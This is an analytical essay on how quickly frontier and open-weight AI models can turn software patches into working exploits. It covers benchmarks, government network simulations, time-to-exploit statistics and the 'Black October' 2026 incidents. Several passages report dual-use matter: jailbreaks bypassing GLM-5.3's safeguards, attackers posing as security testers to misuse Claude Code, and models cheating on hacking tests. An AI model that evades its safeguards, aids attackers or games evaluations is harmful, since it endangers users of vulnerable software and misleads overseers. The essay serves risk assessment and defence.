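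The measured lag for GLM-5.3 depends heavily on the test. On CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known flaws, Z.ai's figures put it ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean no lag. Barry's broader index put it six to seven months behind. In Irregular's set of 13 multistage attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, and Irregular compared its progress to a pattern it first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, which is eight months older. Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and open models appear to have caught up at that sooner than at carrying out a long series of steps.

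### How long was Claude Mythos Preview ahead?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits without human help. The company restricted access to selected defenders so they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. SC Media reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

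Competing closed models came sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and AISI counts it and Mythos Preview together among the largest jumps it has seen. GPT-5.5 was probably still weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of 41 browser flaws in the joint test, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 and GPT-5.5 at 40.7, according to a social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media, so Anthropic's lead over other closed models on this benchmark lasted about three months. OpenAI also restricted its strongest version, so most attackers gained little from this advance.

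Open models took longer. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model at hacking, but well below the strongest closed American models. Semgrep had just seen GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Anthropic's coding tool at detecting one common type of flaw, but the company's Drew Dennison told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing exploits. In July, Kimi K3 still could not produce a full exploit for any of the 41 flaws.

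On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers tested the model, and on 29 September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of attackers. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, so on this benchmark Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasted less than five months.

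Z.ai's two-week delay did little to keep the skill from attackers. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. After the researchers altered its weights, the model refused less often and could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the result supports Anthropic's case for restricting such models. Some outside evidence is consistent with the result. Irregular called GLM-5.3's performance the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model, and Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. But neither finding shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

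Barry's index suggests that it did not, at least across hacking skills as a whole. If his six to seven months are counted back from the model's release in August, they start in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. ExploitBench covers only flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model could match Mythos Preview on that benchmark and still be worse at attacking a company's network.

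The best American models had also improved by July. In that month's test, they produced full exploits for about half of the 41 flaws, while Mythos Preview, the April model, succeeded in about 14% of its attempts in Anthropic's test. The two tests may have used different settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview and not with the best models available in July.

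A November test suggests that open models have stayed close to closed ones. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. Mediafax, citing *Wired*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved customers can use, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the model had to go through one company to reach another, and the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives to DeepSeek's 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could make several attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the OpenAI model.

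### Availability and use

A capability can be available for years before many people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations adopt it slowly. A hospital that wants to use a new model has to check that it is safe, protect patients' data, train staff and reorganise their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings and how people worked in them.

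This is a good reason to doubt that a new model will transform most industries within months of its release, but a much weaker reason to expect slow misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip organisational adoption. A hospital could not accept a drug-prescribing system that failed nine times out of ten, but a criminal working alone needs no compliance approval and can usually try again if a model's exploit fails that often.

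To get the most from a model, attackers also need good software to run it in. In Semgrep's tests, that software often mattered more than the model itself. SC Media reports that GLM-5.2 with a simple prompt scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, while Anthropic's best result with its own coding tool was 37%. GPT-5.5 scored 61% when it ran inside a program Semgrep had built to direct models to the parts of the code most worth examining. Such a program does not come with a model's weights, but once someone publishes a good one, attackers can copy it as easily as the model.

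Large criminal groups have staff, budgets and habits, so they may not switch tools overnight, but they still change faster than many of their targets. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Some defenders move faster than hospitals, though. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's models.

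An invented example shows how the two speeds combine. A dangerous hacking skill appears in a closed model and reaches an open one five months later, and criminals start using it a week after that. A hospital needs 12 months to strengthen its systems. If it starts as soon as the skill appears in the closed model, it is exposed for a little under seven months, compared with almost 12 if it waits for the open model. Toner's adaptation buffer can therefore cut the hospital's exposure by five months, but only if the hospital acts on a skill that ordinary criminals do not yet have.

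## How fast can AI turn a software flaw into a working attack in tests?

Flaws that already have a patch are an obvious target for attackers with a capable model, because the patch shows roughly where to look. A web browser contains millions of lines of code, but a patch may change only a few of them.

The attacker then has to work out what triggers the flaw, usually by making the program crash on demand. The last and often hardest step is turning the crash into control of the computer, despite protections against this. Few people could do this work, and it often took them weeks, so many users could install the patch before attackers had an exploit.

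Even before AI, though, defenders often had less time than this suggests. In *Think Fast*, an analysis by the security company Mandiant, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 and found that attackers had exploited most of them before there was a patch. In about 25 cases, the first known attack came after the patch. Their percentages imply that about 16 of those attacks came within a month, including about seven in the first week, and about nine came later. Xiao and colleagues instead cite the analysis as showing that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

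Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 11,079 published exploits. Half appeared within a month of the patch, and the average delay after the patch was 37 days. Neither analysis measured how long the exploits took to write. The delay can also include time before an attacker starts work or time spent waiting to use a finished exploit. Comparing a one-month delay with an hour in an AI test therefore exaggerates how much AI speeds up the work.

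### The N-day study

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues reported how quickly Anthropic's models could write exploits from patches. They began with 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code in web pages. Each model received the public code changes and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no access to the internet or the original report of the flaw. A crash or an exploit counted only if it worked on the old copy and failed on the new one.

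Claude Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then wrote working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately and kept the fastest of three attempts, so the 12 hours appear to be the time for the slowest of the eight, not the total.

They then tried 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. This was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Mythos Preview wrote eight full exploits that each gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The longest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. The eight cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each.

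Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of Anthropic's public models in the study, was almost as good as Mythos Preview at producing crashes but much worse at turning them into exploits.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox crashes (of 18 flaws) | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows crashes (of 21 flaws) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows exploits | 0 | 8 |

Older models did worse still. Opus 4.5 produced crashes for only two of the Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one Firefox exploit each. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. The researchers gave three models 50 attempts to produce a crash for each Firefox flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one.

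Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which helps customers decide what to patch first. It had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft considered unlikely to be exploited. A company that postponed the low-rated patches would have been vulnerable to that exploit.

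Windows Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to most devices, about 30 times as long as the slowest Windows exploit took to write.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, puts a fix in its public code before it releases the updated browser. The median delay for these patches was 19 days, and the delay was 18 days for the flaw that Mythos Preview exploited first. During the delay, even users who install every update immediately are vulnerable.

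### What the study did not test

Anthropic tested its own models and benefits commercially if customers see them as powerful. The researchers also switched off the safeguards on the public models, so an ordinary customer would have had more trouble getting the same results.

An attacker would have to combine any of these exploits with another method of attack to break into a stranger's computer. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's engine outside the full browser, which has further barriers between a web page and the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the computer.

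The study also left out finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. In the earlier invented example, these steps delayed the attack until at least about day 20, even when writing the exploit took only an hour. A Windows device that Autopatch restarts on day 11 would be safe in that case, but it would be in danger if the attacker had done the other work before the patch came out. Someone who has already broken into a company's network, and only lacks full control of its machines, has done much of that work.

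Xiao and colleagues claim that a lone operator with "no specialized expertise" could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. They did not test this with beginners. Security researchers chose the flaws, built the test machines and wrote the software that checked the results, and the $2,000 does not include their time.

The need for expert help does seem to have fallen, though. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a security researcher describes getting an earlier Claude Opus model to write an exploit for an outdated version of Chrome. The work took a week and cost $2,283, and he spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. A Windows exploit in Anthropic's study cost a similar amount, but Mythos Preview worked without a person guiding it. The comparison is rough because the programs and their protections were different.

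The study may have underestimated the models. Each model had only three attempts at an exploit, and the Firefox test limited each attempt to three million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. AISI has found that tests with modest limits on computing understate what models can do on hacking tasks. An attacker with more money could keep trying, and might succeed with some of the flaws that Mythos Preview failed to exploit.

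### Benchmarks built by outsiders

Anthropic had reported an even larger jump in April. Its researchers gave models 250 attempts at turning known Firefox crashes into exploits, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out that the test removed several of Firefox's protections and that nobody outside the company had replicated it.

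Academic researchers led the work on two newer benchmarks, which partly answers this objection. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic ran its models on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic sent the records to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. Mythos Preview produced a full exploit for 21 flaws. No other model produced any in the same setup, although one produced two with the help of proprietary software.

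The 21 flaws are those that Mythos Preview exploited at least once, whereas the 14% success rate given earlier is the share of all its attempts that succeeded. The best American models in July exploited 20 flaws, about the same number, so the earlier comparison with the 14% probably overstated how far they had moved ahead of Mythos Preview.

The second benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 flaws from a wider range of software. With two hours for each flaw and the main protections switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the benchmark authors' estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview succeeded with about 27% of the flaws it could have exploited. It did much better than Opus 4.6, but most patches in a set like this would still not have led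 to an exploit within two hours.

### Attacks on a simulated network

AISI, which does not sell models, has tested some of the later stages of an attack. In The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation described earlier, a model starts with access to a company's network and has to take over all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

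AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, where the April version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that a model can become noticeably better at hacking without a new name or a public launch.

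These results depend heavily on how much computing the tester allows. According to The Decoder, no model AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million, and it thinks a higher limit would have improved the results.

AISI also tracks progress on shorter hacking tasks, using a measure called the time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at h0 and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

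h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives two estimates of T, the time the horizon takes to double. The estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI cannot tell how much further the model's horizon extends, because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. In May, AISI could not say whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single jump, and it had published no newer estimate by late November.

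The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model is left out. The task times are less certain, since AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Cheating may also have affected some scores. In July, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

The time horizon measures how long a task a model can finish without help, so a doubling time of 4.7 months does not mean that attacks arrive twice as fast after that time. A real attack also depends on whether the target is defended. Neither of AISI's simulated networks had anyone watching for intruders, so the results apply best to small organisations with weak security.

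### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, and noted that GPT-5.5 scored similarly on many tests but caused no catastrophe when OpenAI released it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. Epoch AI says some comparisons that showed the two models performing equally used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests that were too easy to separate them. The index includes results that Anthropic and OpenAI reported themselves, so it is not wholly independent of the developers.

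The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just as Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

Test results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, along with four false alarms. The internet company Cloudflare viewed the model more favourably after trying it on more than 50 of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other frontier models found "a fair number" of the same flaws but stopped before combining them into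 a working exploit. Opus 4.8 had the same limitation in the N-day study.

Mythos Preview also tended to overrate the severity of the flaws it found. Help Net Security reports that it rated eight of 27 catalogued flaws as critical, and that outside reviewers agreed with only one of those ratings. An attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password or key to exploit one of the flaws. Some flaws that look alarming in the code would therefore be of little use in an attack.

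Epoch AI concludes that the model's abilities are "not just hype", and that defenders would have to patch much faster if such models became widely available. The evidence is strongest on writing exploits, and the difficulty of that step had given defenders most of their time to patch.

### Newer models

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Epoch AI judges it modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks that an unreleased model helped develop against widely used software, including browsers and operating systems. Two weeks later, the company released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

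OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real, current software and devices, with no flaws planted for the models to find. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, also ran tests of longer attacks and of evading detection.

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
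|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Multistage attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty levels Irregular assigned in advance are a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for models, since Sol did slightly better on challenges labeled hard than on those labeled easy. The overall improvement is clearer, and Astra found several zero-days that Sol missed.

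OpenAI says Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for hacking, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that strong defences still stopped the model. Both findings can be true because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

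Astra was also hardly better than Sol at evading detection, although it was more than twice as good at multistage attacks. A company that monitors its network closely may therefore still catch an intruder who has a new exploit within hours of a patch's release. A small business with no monitoring has to rely on installing the patch before an attack.

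## Are real cyberattacks arriving sooner, and is AI the cause?

The time that small business has to install a patch depends on real attackers, who may be slower than a model in a test or may have started before the patch existed. The main statistics on how long attackers take have fallen sharply since 2018. But most of the fall came before any AI model could write an exploit for a difficult flaw, and the best-known statistic can fall even if attacks on patched software don't start any sooner.

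### What the statistics measure

The most quoted figure is Mandiant's mean *time-to-exploit*, the time from the release of a patch for a flaw to the first known attack that uses the flaw. An attack that comes before the patch counts as negative. The figures up to 2022 come from Duo, a security company, the 2023 figure comes from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two come from the same site's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

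| Year of the flaws | Mean time-to-exploit | Share first exploited before a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days | About 58% |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days | 61% |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | |

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, instead measures the time from when a flaw becomes public to when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because some flaws reach the list months after they become public.

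Rapid7's interval would shrink if CISA updated its list faster, even if attacks came no sooner. The two measures differ for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October 2026, the patch came out on 21 October, and CISA listed the flaws on 26 October. If the attempt counts as exploitation, Mandiant's method gives −4 days and Rapid7's gives +5.

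Rapid7 also found that the number of newly disclosed, serious flaws with confirmed exploitation roughly doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. That means more work for defenders even if each attack takes as long to arrive as before.

The security company VulnCheck found that, of the flaws it added to its own list in 2024, attackers had exploited about 24% on or before the day of disclosure. The share rose to about 29% for flaws added in 2025. A few extreme cases distort a share less than an average. But this share mostly reflects how common zero-days are, and it doesn't show how quickly attackers exploit the remaining flaws.

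### How the mean can fall when nobody speeds up

Suppose attackers exploit eight flaws 10 days after the patch and two flaws 30 days before it. The mean time-to-exploit is

(8 × 10 − 2 × 30) / 10 = +2 days

If they instead exploit six flaws after the patch and four before it, with the same timing, the mean is

(6 × 10 − 4 × 30) / 10 = −6 days

Attackers have not generally exploited patched flaws any sooner, and the median time from patch to attack is 10 days in both cases. The mean is now negative, even though attackers exploited most of the flaws only after the patch.

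More generally, let z be the share of zero-days. If attackers exploit N-days an average of n days after the patch and zero-days an average of d days before it, then

mean = (1 − z) × n − z × d

With n = 10 and d = 30, every extra 10 percentage points of zero-days lowers the mean by four days.

Mandiant's measure is open to this distortion because it includes zero-days, as its researchers have acknowledged. Duo quotes them as writing that in 2021 and 2022, N-day timelines "may have grown slightly" while the high proportion of zero-days "skewed" the average.

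A few unusual flaws can also change the mean a lot. Seven of the 246 flaws from 2021 and 2022 had no patch, so their intervals kept getting more negative. Mandiant stopped counting at the end of each flaw's year. Without that cut-off, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32.

According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, the five-day mean for 2023 excludes 15 flaws that attackers took unusually long to exploit, and including them raises the mean to 47 days. The 47-day figure looks too high, because the 15 flaws would have to average more than a year and the article mentions only two that took over six months. Still, excluding slow cases lowers the mean, so the fall from 32 days to five is a fair comparison only if Mandiant treated such cases the same way in earlier years.

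The growing share of zero-days cannot explain the whole decline, though. If the share alone had changed between 2021–2022 and 2023, from 62% to 70%, n + d would have to be about 340 days for the mean to fall by 27 days. That would put n at about 240 days, so attackers would have been taking eight months, on average, to exploit an N-day. A Google community manager's post, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), counts 41 N-days in the 2023 data, and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that only two of them took longer than six months to exploit.

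Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting N-days. They exploited 29 of the 93 N-days (31%) in the 2021–2022 data within a month of disclosure, and took more than six months to exploit another 23. In 2023, they exploited 56% within a month.

Part of that improvement may also come from the method, because some slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet. When Mandiant estimated the 2025 figure early in 2026, a flaw from December had been public for only a few months. If attackers first use it in 2027, its interval will be more than a year, but the published figure cannot include it. Recent years therefore tend to look faster than they will once the slow cases are counted.

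Companies have also become better at spotting zero-days, according to CPO Magazine, so some of the apparent increase may be attacks that nobody would have noticed a few years earlier. When investigators can trace an intrusion further back, the date of the first known attack also moves earlier, which lowers the mean time to attack.

### Causes other than AI

Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. Most of that drop, 58 days, had happened by 2023, and ChatGPT was released only in November 2022. The figures cannot show how models as good at writing exploits as Claude Mythos Preview affect attack times, because it was released in April 2026, after the series ends.

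Attackers' use of zero-days had already risen sharply by 2021, when Mandiant counted 80, compared with the previous record of 32 in 2019. Mandiant suggested this was because there was more software to attack and more money going to brokers who buy and sell exploits. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If AI had already made zero-days much easier for attackers to find, the number should have been rising, but the 2025 count was within the range of the previous four years.

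In 2025, companies that sell surveillance tools overtook state espionage groups for the first time among the zero-day users Google could identify, according to TechInformed. These companies have specialists and plenty of money, so they were able to find and exploit flaws before AI was much help.

Widespread attacks show a similar pattern. Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024) found that in 2023 and early 2024, attackers exploited 53% of new widespread threats before a fix was available, compared with 52% in 2021.

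Criminals have also sped up attacks in ways unrelated to writing exploits. Often one group breaks into a network and another uses that access to lock the victim's files and demand a ransom. The median time between the break-in and the handover to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Better cooperation between criminals is enough to explain the drop.

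Attackers got in through exploits in only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. In another 11%, they phoned people and tricked them into giving access. Faster exploit writing would make little difference to a company whose help desk can be tricked into resetting passwords. Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, writes that the company does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI".

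### Where attackers have used AI

Attackers were nonetheless using AI in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that it made them more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords, checks the victim's computer for AI tools and uses any it finds to search for useful files. Other malware queries a language model while it runs, to help it avoid detection. These uses help with other stages of an attack and don't shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first exploit.

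In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more ambitious campaign, in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The attackers told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools, and some of the passwords it reported finding did not work. The main benefit to the attackers was that a few people could run many intrusions at once.

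Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a case that bears more directly on attack time. It was the first time the company had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google's discovery may have prevented the attack. One exploit does not establish a trend, and the finding that AI helped depends on Google's judgement about how someone else wrote the code.

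Known cases probably understate how much attackers use AI. Anthropic could study the espionage campaign because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on a rented server, the model's developer would have had no record of it. However, Anthropic and Google sell AI models and security products, which gives them a commercial reason to publicise such attacks.

Attackers also quickly targeted several new flaws in 2026. The security company Searchlight Cyber released details of a flaw in WordPress, which is software for building websites, in mid-July. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attacks were under way by 20 July. In August, GitLab, whose software stores and manages programmers' code, released a patch for a flaw that let anyone delete projects with a single web request. Field Effect (2026) reports that researchers used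 public information about the patch to reproduce the attack within minutes of disclosure, and that real attempts followed within days.

Attacks this fast don't by themselves show that AI was involved. In 2023, attackers exploited 12% of N-days within a day of disclosure. The GitLab flaw was also simple to exploit once someone had found a vulnerable server.

Two flaws from 2023 suggest a better test. Both had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. One, in a WordPress payment plugin, was easy to exploit, and attacks began the day after someone published an exploit. The other was in Fortinet network devices. It also had a public exploit, but almost three months passed before attackers used it. Help Net Security explains that attackers had to get past several layers of protection, which takes skilled people a long time.

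If AI is shortening attack times, the change should be most visible in flaws that are hard to exploit, like Fortinet's, because attackers were already quick to exploit easy ones. Some flaws will also remain unused however easy exploits become to make. Of the 2023 flaws for which someone had published an exploit or a demonstration, 72% had no known attacks, which suggests that attackers often had little interest in them.

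### "Black October"

In October 2026, several serious flaws and breaches became public within a few days, and people online began calling the month "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which one user called the previous 48 hours the most serious in the history of cybersecurity.

The name covers very different events. The backup program AOMEI Backupper appeared on the list because attackers had tampered with its update servers between April and July. Zeabur, a company that hosts software, disclosed a breach affecting more than 320,000 account records. Other items were newly discovered flaws with no known attacks. The table lists the main items in Hacktron's account.

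| Problem | Fixed or blocked | First reported attack or attempt | Time from fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 17 October | −4 days |
| Flaw in Brotli, Google's compression software | 21 October | 26 October | 5 days |
| First GitLab flaw | 12 October | By 20 October | About 8 days |
| Flaws in Plex, home media software | Early August | 17 October | Over 2 months |
| Second GitLab flaw | 21 October | None reported | |
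| Weak keys at eMudhra, which certifies websites | 17 October | None reported | |

The choice of starting date matters a lot in these few cases. If Plex counts as 70 days, the mean for the four cases with attacks or attempted attacks is about 20 days. But a detailed account of the Plex flaws did not appear until 16 October, and attacks began the next day. Counting Plex from that date lowers the mean to 2.5 days.

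It is less clear who found the flaws, or how. Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software* (2026) links to a story whose headline credits AI with uncovering the PHP flaws. The second GitLab flaw was in every version since 2014, according to *Siber kıyamet mi yaşanıyor?* (2026) from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. AI can review code without tiring, so it might find the kind of flaw that people missed for 12 years. If AI did find some of these flaws for defenders, it made software safer in the long run, but each patch also gave attackers another flaw to study.

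PHP2Shell was the most alarming of the October flaws. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that an attacker could run code on a web server by sending it a request, without a password and before the website's own software could check anything. Several hospitals, schools and government bodies in Europe took their websites offline as a precaution. Amazon recorded an attacker on 17 October and does not know how that attacker had learned of the flaws four days before the public did.

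After the patch, many attackers tried to use PHP2Shell, but few are known to have succeeded. A server's memory layout depends on its version of PHP and the software around it, so an exploit that works on one server usually fails on another. On 26 October, the security company Dream Research reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw and taken full control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Unit 42 checked the attackers' tools and confirmed the result. Another security company, Wiz, had seen no complete break-ins through PHP2Shell among the systems it monitors.

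The other attacks did less visible damage. Criminals used the Plex flaws to install cryptocurrency-mining programs on computers whose owners had not installed a patch from August. Someone tried to attack a server through the Brotli flaw, but when the security company ELLIO repeated the attack 50 times in its lab, the last step failed every time. On 27 October, CISA nevertheless listed the flaw as exploited. Attackers also used the first GitLab flaw against the code server of the Alpine Linux project. The project found no sign that they got in, but it rebuilt the server and reset every password because it could not be sure.

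PHP2Shell is the closest match to the test suggested by the Fortinet flaw. It was hard to exploit, yet attackers controlled 24 firewalls within five days of the patch, compared with almost three months for the Fortinet flaw. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new target within hours. Dream Research saw signs that the attackers had used AI-assisted tools, but it had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Someone had been trying to use the flaws since at least 17 October, so the attackers may have had a head start. The speed of the attack is consistent with AI reducing the time needed to exploit difficult flaws, but skilled people with early information could have been as fast.

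On 19 November, PHP's maintainers fixed another serious flaw, phpAfterShell, which the security company Depthfirst says it found. Servers with the October patches remained vulnerable until their owners installed the November patch, according to The Hacker News' *phpAfterShell Explained* (2026).

### Did October prove the critics of open models right?

A few weeks before these events, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that the danger from open-weight models was exaggerated. GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, had been freely available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence of change. He concluded that if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in risk. He added that critics of open models had made a testable prediction that seemed likely to be wrong.

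Lambert (2026) returned to the subject after October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He writes that he largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and that he is not a security expert. He expects the industry to be forced into a costly change in how it handles software, and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

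Lambert distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. October was clearly an example of companies having to work harder. As an example, he cites a web page, built by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it. He points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

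Little in the October record can be attributed to open models in particular. The open models that Hacktron tested could not adapt the PHP2Shell exploit to a new target, and nobody has identified which model, if any, was used in the attack on the firewalls. But attackers using an open model would be hard to trace, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that none was used than it would be for a closed model.

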